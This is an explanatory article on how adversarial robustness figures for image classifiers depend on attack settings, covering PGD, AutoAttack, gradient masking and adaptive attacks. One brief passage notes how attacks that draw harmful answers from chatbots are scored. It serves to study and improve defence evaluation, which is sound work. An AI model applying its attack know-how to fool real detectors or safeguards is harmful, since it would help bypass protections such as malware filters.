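# Adversarial Robustness Results: How They Depend on Settings and Test Data, and What They Say About Real Threats

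## What a robustness figure measures

Adversarial robustness is how well a machine-learning model keeps giving correct answers when someone alters its inputs to make it fail. An adversarial example is an input altered this way that the model gets wrong. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the terminology guide of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, trace early instances to 1988 and attacks on spam filters to 2004. The field grew large after 2013, when two groups independently found how to compute adversarial examples from a model's gradients.

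The standard illustration of an adversarial example is a photograph of a pig, used in the MIT lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018). Adding noise too faint for a person to see makes the classifier label the picture an airliner. Random noise only occasionally changes the label, so someone has to compute which pixels to brighten and which to darken.

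Researchers usually summarize the results of such tests with one number. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes a public leaderboard that uses images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The top model in 2021 classified 92% of the ordinary test images correctly, and 67% after an attacker had altered them. The 67% is the model's robust accuracy, which can't be interpreted without many details about how the test was run.

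### The attacker in the fine print

Most of the conditions attached to a robustness figure are in the threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can change. An attacker may want any wrong answer or a particular one. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences by Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), gives the example of a malware author, who wants the detector to pass a malicious file as harmless and may have no interest in making it flag a harmless file as malicious.

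Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the model, and this greatly affects the robustness score. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters, while a black-box attacker sees at most its outputs. An attacker without full access can use a transfer attack, computing adversarial examples on a different model and trying them on the target in the hope that the two share weaknesses. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) report that their CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy against a white-box attack and about 64% against black-box and transfer attacks.

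The perturbation budget, ε, limits how far the attacker may change an image, according to a chosen measure of distance. The most common measure is the maximum norm ($\ell_\infty$), which lets every pixel change by up to ε. The Euclidean norm ($\ell_2$) limits the overall size of the change. For CIFAR-10, the RobustBench leaderboard sets the maximum-norm budget at 8/255, or 8 steps on the 255-step brightness scale of a digital image. Budgets are this small so that the correct label stays the same. If the attacker could turn the picture of the pig into one of an airliner, a model that answered "airliner" would be right.

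All the attacks discussed so far are evasion attacks, which alter the inputs to a trained model. Poisoning attacks tamper with the training data or the training process. Membership inference attacks use a model's behaviour to work out whether a particular record was in its training data.

### Robust accuracy and attack success rate

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every change the budget permits. For a model $f$ and $n$ test inputs $x_i$ with right answers $y_i$,

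$$\mathrm{RA}(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\;\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\big]$$

The bracket equals 1 when the model gets the altered input right and 0 otherwise. The minimum is over every permitted change δ, and there are a huge number of these, so an input scores 0 if even one of them makes the model wrong. The formula then averages these scores over the test inputs.

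Deliberately searching for inputs that make a system fail is a far harsher test than adding random noise and counting mistakes. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have about a 0.1% chance of finding even one failure, but an attacker who can search for the failure doesn't have to rely on chance.

The attack success rate describes the same experiment from the attacker's side, as the share of attack goals achieved under a stated rule for counting attempts. The 2021 leaderboard entry, for example, got 33% of all test images wrong under attack, but it got nearly 8% wrong even without an attack. The attack success rate is therefore 33% if every test image counts, and 28% if only the images the model first classified correctly count. Both figures are fair descriptions, and papers differ on whether to count inputs that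 the model already got wrong.

Successful attacks are much harder to count for language models. An attack on an image classifier succeeds when the label is wrong, but an attack that tries to draw a "harmful" answer out of a chatbot needs a judge (a person, a rule or another model) to decide whether the answer counts, so the success rate depends partly on the judge. There is also no natural ε, since researchers almost always let the attacker type anything. *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out both the need for a judge and the lack of a natural ε.

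### How an attack searches

To score an input 0, someone has to find a harmful change. The workhorse is projected gradient descent (PGD). It uses the model's loss $L$, a number that is high when the model gives the right answer a low probability. Training adjusts the model to lower the loss. PGD holds the model fixed and adjusts the input to raise it. For the maximum norm, one step is

$$x^{t+1}=\mathrm{clip}\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{t},y)\big),\;x-\varepsilon,\;x+\varepsilon\Big)$$

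It is easiest to read from the inside out.

1. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each pixel, the direction in which the loss rises and how steeply.
2. The sign function throws away the steepness and keeps the direction. Under the maximum norm there is no saving in moving one pixel less than another, so every pixel with a non-zero gradient moves by the same amount.
3. The step size α sets that amount.
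4. The clip function pulls back any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its value in the original image $x$. This is the "projection" in the name.

The attack then computes a new gradient at the new image and takes another step. Suppose a pixel starts at brightness 100, with ε = 8 and α = 2. If the gradient keeps pointing upwards, the pixel goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108, then stays at 108 however long the attack runs. If the gradient changes sign, the pixel's brightness goes back down.

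*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced an attack that is older than PGD and needs less computation. It takes a single step of size ε, which works well only if the slope at the starting point stays accurate across the whole budget. PGD recomputes the slope after each step, and testers often run it from several random starting points in case one run gets stuck. Mądry and colleagues tried 100,000 starting points for each of a handful of images and found that the final losses for each image were similar. They conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but allowed that there might be isolated points with much higher loss that such attacks don't find.

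The same machinery drives the best-known defence. Adversarial training trains a model on inputs that an attack has altered during training, and its aim is a minimum wrapped around a maximum:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which the trainer reruns against the current parameters θ. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the examples the attack finds. By training against their one-step attack, Goodfellow and colleagues cut one digit-reading network's error rate on adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. They tested with the same kind of attack they trained on, so the result gives little idea of how the network would have done against a stronger attack.

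### Upper bounds and lower bounds

When PGD finds a harmful change to an input, it proves that the model is not robust on that input, and anyone can check this by running the model. Finding no harmful change is only weak evidence of robustness, because PGD may have missed one within the budget.

The robust accuracy a paper reports is therefore nearly always the share of inputs on which a particular attack failed. This is an upper bound on the true figure, since a better attack within the same budget might succeed on more inputs. Computing the true figure is generally infeasible. Croce and colleagues note that for the usual distance measures the problem is NP-hard even for a single-layer network, which in practice rules out a fast exact method for large networks.

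A weak attack always makes a model look more robust than it is, and adding test images doesn't reduce this error. An ordinary test score, measured on a random sample, can be too high or too low, and its error shrinks with more test data. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) call the error from a weak attack the model's obscurity to that attack, and define it as the true worst-case loss minus the loss the attack caused.

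A stronger attack can remove most of a robustness score. The defence PixelDefend scored 75% on CIFAR-10 under its original style of evaluation, but its accuracy fell below 10% when Uesato and colleagues attacked it with a method that needs no gradients. In the same comparison, an adversarially trained network started at 47% and barely changed. Ranking the two by their scores before the stronger attack would have put the weaker defence first. For reasons like this, *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) offers AutoAttack only as a minimum test. AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks that needs no manual tuning.

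A certificate comes at the problem from the other side. It is a proof that no change within the budget can alter the model's answer on a given input. Wong and Kolter (2017) build one in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*. Rather than search for a bad input, they compute a region that is certain to contain every internal state the network could reach within the budget. If the whole region gives the right answer, no attack can succeed. But the region is larger than it needs to be, so it may take in bad states that no real input would produce, and the method then raises an alarm over a harmless input. It misses no adversarial example and flags some inputs that are perfectly safe, which makes the share of inputs it clears a lower bound. On the same test inputs,

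$$\text{certified accuracy}\;\le\;\text{true robust accuracy}\;\le\;\text{accuracy under attack}$$

The lower bound is often much too low, especially for networks that weren't trained with certification in mind, so the RobustBench leaderboard leaves out certificates.

### A worked example

All three numbers are easy to compute for a linear classifier. For example, a classifier with two inputs might compute the score $3x_1-x_2$ and predict class +1 if the score is positive and class −1 if it is negative. The margin of a point is its score multiplied by its true class, so a positive margin means the prediction is right. If four test points have margins of 0.2, 0.6, 1.0 and 2.0, the classifier gets all four right when there is no attack.

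An attacker can now shift each coordinate of an input by up to ε. The worst attack on a point of class +1 lowers $x_1$ by ε and raises $x_2$ by ε, which reduces the point's margin by 3ε + ε = 4ε. For class −1 the shifts reverse and the margin falls by the same amount. In general the margin falls by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, the budget times the sum of the absolute weights, a formula that Goodfellow and colleagues derive for logistic regression. No attack within the budget can reduce the margin further, so here, unlike in most cases, the true robust accuracy can be calculated exactly.

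| Margin before attack | True worst case, ε = 0.1 | True worst case, ε = 0.2 | PGD stopped early, ε = 0.2 | Loose certificate, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.6 | −0.2 | −1.0 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| **Share above zero** | **75%** | **50%** | **75%** | **25%** |

Doubling the budget to 0.2 lowers true robust accuracy from 75% to 50%. The fourth column shows a flawed test at this larger budget. Starting from the original point with a step size of 0.05, PGD needs four steps to reach the edge of the budget, but here the tester stops it after two. Each input has moved by only 0.1 and the margins have fallen by 0.4 instead of 0.8, so the test reports 75% when the true figure is 50%. The run looks normal because every step raised the loss, so the tester doesn't realize that the reported figure is for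 half the stated budget.

The last column shows a certificate that is sound but crude. It uses the larger weight in place of both weights, which puts the loss at 6ε, or 1.2. It therefore certifies only the point with margin 2.0, although the point with margin 1.0 is also safe.

With two inputs the damage is modest. With $n$ inputs and an average absolute weight of $m$, the margin falls by $\varepsilon mn$, so the damage can grow with the number of pixels even though each pixel changes no more than before. Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrate this on a linear model that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on ordinary images to 99% under attack at ε = 0.25, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. People can still read digits altered by that much.

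### Two questions about any such figure

In the example above, changing the budget and cutting the attack short each moved the robustness figure by 25 points, on the same classifier and the same four data points. The defence's training, the choice of test data and the scoring rule can also change the figure. Vassilev and colleagues observe that results in this field are routinely incomparable because papers use different assumptions and methods.

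A robustness figure gives only limited information about danger outside the laboratory. Some researchers measure robustness because they expect an attacker. Others want to know how a system behaves in the worst case, or how far machine vision still is from human vision, and their threat models need not resemble any real attacker. Carlini and colleagues think that a model that fails against small perturbations will almost certainly fail under more realistic threat models, though passing the test does not show that it would hold up there. How much harm such a failure could do depends on factors that robust accuracy leaves out, starting with whether an attacker can reach the model at all.

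## How attack settings change the result

The tester in the example above stopped PGD too early and reported 75% when the true figure was 50%. Besides the number of steps, an attack's settings are the step size, the number of starting points, the loss function, and the norm and budget that limit the change. The norm and budget define which changes count as an attack, so altering them alters what the test measures. The other settings only affect how well the attack searches, and a poor choice makes a network look more robust than it is.

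### Step size and iterations

No single step size works best against every network. Croce and Hein ran PGD with 100 iterations and five restarts against 43 networks, using step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε. With one choice of loss, a network defended by bilateral adversarial training had 61.4% robust accuracy at the smallest step, 53.8% at the middle one and 38.2% at the largest. A tester who used only ε/10 would have overstated its robustness by at least 23 points. On a network trained with a variant of adversarial training that needs less computation, robust accuracy instead rose with step size, from 45.5% to 46.4% to 50.0%.

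It is odd that a step of 2ε ever works best, because it spans the full width of the budget and a pixel can only jump from one edge of the allowed range to the other. Croce and Hein think this happens on networks whose loss surfaces make the gradient a poor guide, and that such large steps amount to a partly informed random search. If the largest step works best, there is reason to suspect that gradient-based attacks are failing on that network.

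Running an attack for too few iterations can make a defence look more robust than it is. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) repeated the evaluation of an ensemble defence whose inventors had used 10 steps of PGD. On 100 test images, the defence's accuracy under attack was 48% with 10 steps and 0% with 100.

More iterations don't by themselves make an attack stronger, because a fixed step size limits where PGD can go. Suppose the loss is highest when a certain pixel has brightness 103, and the pixel starts at 100 with a step size of 2. PGD moves it to 102 and then to 104, past the peak, so the gradient sends it back to 102. The pixel then alternates between 102 and 104, and further steps don't help. A smaller step would get closer to 103, but it would also keep the attack at the nearest peak, when there might be a higher one elsewhere within the perturbation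 budget.

Croce and Hein ran PGD for 1,000 iterations on four adversarially trained networks, with seven step sizes from 2ε down to ε/100. The loss stopped rising after a few iterations except at very small step sizes, and those didn't give better final results. A high iteration count in a paper is therefore weak evidence that the attack was strong.

### Restarts

Random restarts take a lot of computation, and the benefit of adding more falls quickly. The original evaluation of one defence in Croce and Hein's collection used 180 restarts of 200 iterations each, or 36,000 gradient computations for each image that withstood them all, and reported 52.81% robust accuracy. AutoAttack gave 52.84% with far less computation.

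Adding a single random start to an attack makes little difference on ordinary adversarially trained networks. In *Less Is More?*, Melis, Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack with and without random starts on three such networks, and the success rate typically changed by 0.1 percentage points or less, not always in the same direction. This fits the earlier finding by Mądry and colleagues that runs from different starting points end with similar losses. The result doesn't carry over to networks with rugged loss surfaces, where one run may easily get stuck.

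### The loss function

A classifier gives each class a raw score, or logit, written $z_i$. It then converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

PGD usually increases the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network gives to the correct class $y$. The best-known alternative is the CW loss, named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner. It equals the highest logit among the wrong classes minus the correct class's logit, so it is positive exactly when the network is wrong.

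Croce and Hein compared the two losses on their 43 networks. They used the standard version of PGD that most often gave the lowest robust accuracy, with a step size of ε/4 and momentum (each step carries over part of the previous one). Average robust accuracy was 54.84% against cross-entropy and 50.42% against the CW loss. Most of this 4.4-point gap comes from a few networks on which the two losses gave very different results. In the most extreme case, a network's robust accuracy was 85.7% against cross-entropy and 0.5% against the CW loss, with every other setting the same.

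### Why multiplying the logits can defeat PGD

One cause of such gaps is in the formula for the gradient. Written in terms of logits, the cross-entropy is

$$\mathrm{CE}=-z_y+\log\sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Differentiating with respect to the input $x$, and using the fact that the probabilities add up to 1, gives

$$\nabla_x\mathrm{CE}=-\nabla_x z_y+\sum_j p_j\nabla_x z_j=\sum_{j\neq y}p_j\,\big(\nabla_x z_j-\nabla_x z_y\big)$$

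Each bracket is the direction that raises a wrong logit relative to the right one, which is what an attacker needs, but it is multiplied by the probability of that wrong class. If the network is very confident in the right class, all these probabilities are tiny and so is the gradient. In exact arithmetic this wouldn't matter for the maximum norm, since PGD keeps only the sign, but computers can round a tiny gradient to zero, which loses the sign.

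If a two-class network gives the right class a logit of 5 and the wrong class a logit of 0, the wrong class has a probability of $1/(1+e^{5})$, or about 0.0067, and PGD works normally. Multiplying all the network's logits by 100 doesn't change which logit is larger on any input, so the network's decisions and true robust accuracy stay the same. But the margin is now 500, and the probability of the wrong class is about $e^{-500}$, or $10^{-217}$. The smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can store is about $10^{-45}$, so the computer stores zero.

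The gradient is then exactly zero, so PGD doesn't change any pixels. Adjusting the step size or running more iterations makes no difference, and the tester records the image as robust. The gradient rounds to zero for any margin above roughly 104, so multiplying by 21 instead of 100 would be enough here.

Croce and Hein found a real network with this problem. It classified 81.30% of ordinary test images correctly, and all six versions of PGD with cross-entropy gave the same robust accuracy, 78.94%. The identical result across very different step sizes strongly suggests that the attack wasn't moving from its starting point. PGD with the CW loss lowered the network's robust accuracy to about 40%. Dividing the logits by a constant before computing the cross-entropy also gave a much more accurate result. The network's inventors had reported 43%, so they had evidently not relied on the failing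 attack.

Defensive distillation trains a network in a way that makes it extremely confident. Its original evaluation gave a robust accuracy of 95% on the 100 images that Pintor and colleagues used. When they changed the attack to use the logits, robust accuracy fell to 1%.

### The DLR loss

Croce and Hein designed a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the logits, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

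$$\text{DLR loss}=\frac{\text{CW loss}}{z_{\text{first}}-z_{\text{third}}}$$

Here $z_{\text{first}}$ is the largest logit and $z_{\text{third}}$ the third largest, so the denominator measures the spread of the top three logits. Since this loss needs a third class, we add one to the example with a logit of −5. The loss is (0 − 5)/(5 + 5) = −0.5 before scaling and −500/1,000 = −0.5 after multiplying the logits by 100. The factor cancels for every input, so the gradient is also unchanged and PGD takes the same steps as before.

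With the same version of PGD, DLR gave an average robust accuracy of 50.47%, almost the same as the CW loss. But the CW loss did much worse on some networks, where it left robust accuracy up to 21 points higher than DLR did. It never beat DLR by more than 5 points.

DLR can't be used on a model with only two classes, such as a detector that labels files malicious or harmless. It can also break down when a network gives all classes nearly the same score, because the denominator is then close to zero. Pintor and colleagues found this problem in a defence that adds a class for rejecting suspicious inputs. The model's robust accuracy was 20% under an attack with DLR, but 2% when the same attack used cross-entropy.

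### Auto-PGD and AutoAttack

Auto-PGD is Croce and Hein's attempt to take the step size out of the tester's hands. It starts with a step of 2ε, to explore the whole budget, and halves it when progress slows. The user chooses only the number of iterations. In a run of 100, the attack reviews its progress after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if either of these is true:

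1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last review raised the loss.
2. The step size stayed the same at the last review, and the best loss found so far hasn't improved since then.

At the first review, the attack halves the step size unless at least 17 of the 22 steps raised the loss. After each halving, it goes back to the best point it has found and continues from there. If a pixel's value kept jumping back and forth over a peak in the loss, too few steps would raise the loss, and the smaller steps that follow would bring the value closer to the peak.

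Auto-PGD beat the best of six ordinary PGD versions on 32 of the 43 networks with cross-entropy and on 35 with DLR. Most exceptions were networks where the suspicious 2ε step worked best. The networks' average robust accuracy against Auto-PGD was 54.00% with cross-entropy and 48.53% with DLR, so the better step-size rule lowered robust accuracy by between one and two points, clearly less than switching away from cross-entropy did.

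AutoAttack combines two versions of Auto-PGD with two older attacks:

1. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, for 100 iterations.
2. Auto-PGD with a targeted form of DLR. It makes nine runs of 100 iterations, each aiming for a different one of the nine likeliest wrong classes.
3. FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary), which looks for the smallest change that alters the decision, again with nine target classes.
4. Square Attack, a black-box attack that changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help. It uses up to 5,000 queries and no gradients.

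An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. The attacks are combined because each one does badly on some network. On its worst network, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left robust accuracy 89 percentage points higher than the best of the four attacks did. The same gap was 70 points for Square Attack and 59 for FAB, but less than 12 for the targeted DLR attack.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack with the same settings on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Of the 49 models without random components, 48 were less robust than their papers had reported. Thirteen lost more than 10 percentage points, including eight that lost more than 30. The largest drop was for a digit classifier, which fell from a published 64.25% to zero. Seven of nine further test cases with randomized defences also lost more than 10 points. Some of the original figures came from only part of the test set, which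 could explain small differences but not drops this large.

The corrections also changed the ranking of defences. One defence had reported 68.7% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, well above the 47.0% of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network. Under AutoAttack, that defence scored 36.5% and their network scored 44.0%. Many researchers had published their defences after guidelines for testing robustness were available, and Croce and Hein conclude that guidelines aren't enough without a test procedure that needs no tuning.

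### Detecting a failed attack

AutoAttack gives a better number but doesn't explain what was wrong with the old one. Pintor and colleagues devised six automatic checks, which they call indicators of attack failure, to find the fault:

- The gradient is zero or can't be computed, as in the logit example.
- The loss jumps around. The check makes 100 tiny random changes to the image and raises an alarm if the loss differs by 10% or more on average.
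- The attack passed through an adversarial example on its way but returned a later point that isn't one.
- The attack was still making progress when it ended. The threshold is 1% of the total improvement within the last 10 iterations.
- The adversarial example fools the substitute model used to compute it, but not the real target.
- The attack fails even with an unlimited budget. Since the attacker could then replace the image with one of another class, success must be possible and the search itself is at fault.

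Pintor and colleagues found the returned-point error in the PGD code of the four most widely used attack libraries: Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks.

They then used the checks to repair the evaluations of seven defences. The table gives robust accuracy on 100 images, next to the results of Auto-PGD with its standard settings.

| Defence | Original attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | Repaired attack |
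|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all (very uneven loss) | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Random image transformations | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Diverse ensemble | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Detector of adversarial examples | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
| Rejection class | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

In four of the seven rows, the better of the two Auto-PGD columns is about as good as the repaired attack, which supports running both losses. In the other three, automatic step sizes weren't enough, and someone had to rebuild the attack around the defence (an adaptive attack). Pintor and colleagues mostly picked defences already known to have faulty evaluations, so the sample isn't random. They also warn that passing all six checks doesn't rule out a stronger attack.

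### Norms, budgets and robustness curves

Even with a perfect search, the result would depend on the choice of norm and budget. Besides the maximum and Euclidean norms, researchers use the $\ell_1$ norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes, and the $\ell_0$ norm, which counts how many values have changed. Both allow large changes to a small part of the image.

A network trained against one kind of change may do badly against another. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) tested 20 CIFAR-10 defences under all four norms. One network trained for the maximum norm kept 66.5% accuracy under AutoAttack at the usual budget of 8/255, but only 9.1% at an $\ell_1$ budget of 12. A network trained for the $\ell_1$ norm kept 35.5% and 52.0% in the same two tests, so which of the two is more robust depends on the norm used in the attack.

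The budget can also change the order. A robustness curve shows this by plotting robust accuracy at every budget. If $d(x)$ is the size of the smallest change that makes the model wrong on $x$, then

$$\rho(\varepsilon)=\text{share of test inputs with } d(x)>\varepsilon$$

For the four-point linear classifier in the earlier example, $d$ is the margin divided by 4, which gives 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and 0.5. The curve starts at 100% and drops by 25 points at each of these values, reaching zero at 0.5. The 75% at ε = 0.1 and the 50% at ε = 0.2 are two points on this curve.

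When Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack at ten budgets under the Euclidean norm, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking. Some of these changes are trivial. At a budget near zero, the networks are ranked by ordinary accuracy, and at a very large one, every network's accuracy is close to zero, so tiny differences determine the order. But the ranking also changed meaningfully at intermediate budgets, where some networks that were ahead of others at the standard budget fell behind them at a larger one. Under the maximum norm, only one pair swapped places above the standard budget, so the problem seems to be smaller there.

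### Searching for the smallest change

PGD and AutoAttack test one fixed budget per run, so drawing a curve with them takes many runs. A minimum-norm attack estimates $d(x)$ directly. The Fast Minimum-Norm attack (FMN), for example, follows the gradient to change the image, tightening its limit on the size of the change whenever the current image fools the model and loosening it otherwise. One run gives a distance for each image, which is enough to draw the whole curve.

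In *HO-FMN*, Mura, Floris and colleagues (2024) tuned FMN's settings separately for each target network. They combined three losses with several rules for updating the image and shrinking the steps, giving 12 configurations. They ran 32 trials for each configuration, using a statistical model fitted to the earlier trials to choose the next settings, with the aim of minimizing the median change. They then ran the three best configurations for each CIFAR-10 network on 1,000 fresh images.

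With the best of its three tuned configurations, FMN lowered the robust accuracy of the nine CIFAR-10 networks by two to four points more than with its default settings. The best initial step size differed about tenfold between networks, which is further evidence against a universal default. Compared with the better of the two Auto-PGD versions, the tuned attack was at most 1.4 points stronger on seven networks and 0.2 points weaker, or two images out of 1,000, on the other two. Tuning one configuration took 263 seconds, compared with about 7.5 seconds for a single run of FMN on the same 128 images.

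### Comparing the attacks themselves

Since testers can now choose from a very large number of attacks, AttackBench ranks the attacks instead of the defences. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, describe the results for 102 attacks on nine networks, all with the same limit on the number of times an attack may run the model or compute a gradient. AttackBench pools the smallest change that any attack found for each image, and uses the resulting curve as the best known result. An attack's optimality measures how close its own curve comes:

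$$\text{optimality}=\frac{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_{0}-A}{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_{0}-A_{\text{best}}}$$

$A$ is the area under the attack's curve, $A_{\text{best}}$ is the area under the best known curve, and $\varepsilon_0$ is the budget at which the best known curve reaches zero. In the linear example, $\varepsilon_0$ is 0.5, $\rho(0)$ is 1 and the true curve has an area of 0.2375. An attack that always used twice the necessary change would have an area of 0.35 up to $\varepsilon_0$, so its optimality would be 0.15/0.2625, or 57%.

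The most worrying result is that the same attack can perform very differently depending on the software library. On CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD reached an optimality of 90.9% in AdvLib and 26% in ART. Cinà and colleagues attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss. A paper that names only "Auto-PGD" as its attack therefore omits the implementation, which can matter more than the choice between two good attacks. Optimality is also measured against the best known curve, which depends on the attacks in the pool, so an attack with 100% optimality may still miss adversarial examples.

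### Is AutoAttack still good enough?

For adversarially trained networks under the maximum norm, later work has barely changed AutoAttack's figures. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (Liu, Peng and Tang, 2022) presents a program that builds a set of attacks by repeatedly adding whichever one gains the most successes per extra iteration. The resulting sets beat the best known result on 29 of 45 top defences from RobustBench, but on the leading CIFAR-10 entries they improved on AutoAttack by less than 0.1 points.

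AutoAttack may include more attacks than it needs. Melis and colleagues removed its parts one at a time. On one adversarially trained network, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy succeeded on 28.6% of images, and adding the targeted DLR attack raised this to 32.2%. FAB and Square Attack added nothing, while the average number of queries per image rose from 1,440 to 6,683. But on a network whose defence hides its gradients, Square Attack raised the success rate from 75.6% to 86.5%. Testers can't know beforehand which kind of network they have, so Square Attack is a sensible precaution even though it usually adds nothing.

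Scionis and colleagues made the broadest challenge to AutoAttack. They used 17 networks to select sets of minimum-norm attacks, then tested the sets on 13 others, allowing up to 12,000 queries per image. Over the whole robustness curve, their sets did at least as well as AutoAttack on all 13 networks for the $\ell_1$ norm, 12 for the Euclidean norm and 10 for the maximum norm. At the standard Euclidean budget, they lowered robust accuracy by an average of 1.5 points more than AutoAttack did, and by nearly 5 points more on one network. At the standard maximum-norm budget, AutoAttack lowered it by an average of 0.2 points more than their sets did.

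Several methods agree to within a few tenths of a point, which is reassuring, but they aren't independent. Nearly all of them follow gradients and use the same few losses, so an error they share wouldn't show up as disagreement. Every attack in Scionis and colleagues' pool needs gradients, so, as they acknowledge, the pool won't faithfully evaluate a defence that hides gradients.

AutoAttack also falls short on such defences. On the k-winners-take-all network it left 18.5% robust accuracy, but when Croce and Hein ran Square Attack alone with twice as many queries and ten restarts, the figure fell to 8.0% on 500 images. AutoAttack's default settings were therefore too weak here, and its output doesn't show how far the figure is from the worst case. It also has no version for the $\ell_0$ norm, and its DLR part can't handle two-class models. Pintor and colleagues found a further problem: if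 AutoAttack fails on an image, it returns the original, which spoils any test that passes the altered images on to another model.

### RobustBench

RobustBench addresses some of these problems by listing, for each defence, both the AutoAttack figure and the lowest figure anyone has found. It also flags an entry as doubtful when Square Attack does better than the attacks that use gradients, since that suggests the gradients are misleading. A faulty evaluation can go unflagged if Square Attack also fails.

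RobustBench still had the same basic design when Scionis and colleagues described it in 2026. It ranked networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack at one budget per norm, and didn't cover changes confined to a few pixels. The scores have gone up. The leading CIFAR-10 entry for the maximum norm scored 66.6% in January 2022. By 2024, Mura and colleagues were testing a network from the collection that kept 71.7% accuracy on 1,000 images against their tuned attack. The network's makers had used a better image generator to produce extra training data.

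## Why attacks must be adapted to the defence

Auto-PGD's automatic tuning wasn't enough against three of the seven defences Pintor and colleagues re-examined. Better tuning can't help much when a defence has changed the information the attack relies on.

A defence can stop every published attack without being any harder to break. Carlini (2018), in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, illustrates this with a toy cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet. An attacker can break it by moving each letter back 13 places. Moving the letters 14 places instead defeats that exact attack, but the new cipher is no safer, because the attacker only has to change one number.

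An adaptive attack is designed after the defence is complete, by someone who knows how the defence works. Assuming the attacker has this knowledge is standard in security and is known as Kerckhoffs' principle. Carlini and colleagues let the defender keep a small secret, such as a cryptographic key, if it is easy to replace and the attacker can't work it out by querying the system. Fresh random numbers for each input meet these conditions, but a fixed random vector added to every output doesn't, because an attacker could find it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

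### How a defence hides its gradients

Gradient masking occurs when a defence leaves attacks without useful gradients, although adversarial examples may still exist within the budget. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that follows from the defence's design, and describes three ways it happens.

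One is a step with no usable slope. Suppose we add a filter to the linear classifier from the first section, with score $3x_1-x_2$, that rounds both inputs to the nearest 0.1. The score is now flat almost everywhere, so the gradient is zero and PGD stays where it started. If the four test points lie on multiples of 0.1, the tester records 100% robust accuracy at ε = 0.2. The true figure is still 50%, because shifting an input by 0.2 also shifts its rounded value by 0.2. Here the tester could get the right answer by leaving out the rounding when computing the gradient and including it when checking the result. Many real filters also return an image close to the original, so similar reasoning often applies to them.

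Randomness causes a different problem. If the defence resizes each image at random, or switches off random parts of the network, the gradient from one run reflects that run's random choices. The attacker needs an input that works on average, so the useful gradient is an average over $k$ random choices $t_i$:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[L(t(x),y)\big]\approx\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_x L(t_i(x),y)$$

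Restarting the attack many times is a poor substitute, since every restart still follows a noisy gradient at each step.

The third cause is a long chain of computation, as in filters that clean an image by running a network repeatedly. If each of 200 repetitions halves the gradient, it shrinks to about $10^{-60}$ of its original size, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to zero, as it did with the scaled logits. The gradient can also become too large to store, for example if each repetition doubles it.

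### Nine defences from 2018

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading conference. Each paper argued, but did not prove, that its method withstood white-box attacks. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients. New attacks that stayed within each paper's threat model broke six of these completely and one partly. Without added adversarial training, the six had at most 9% accuracy under these attacks. The other two defences were the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues and a variant of it, and Athalye and colleagues couldn't lower the figures claimed for either.

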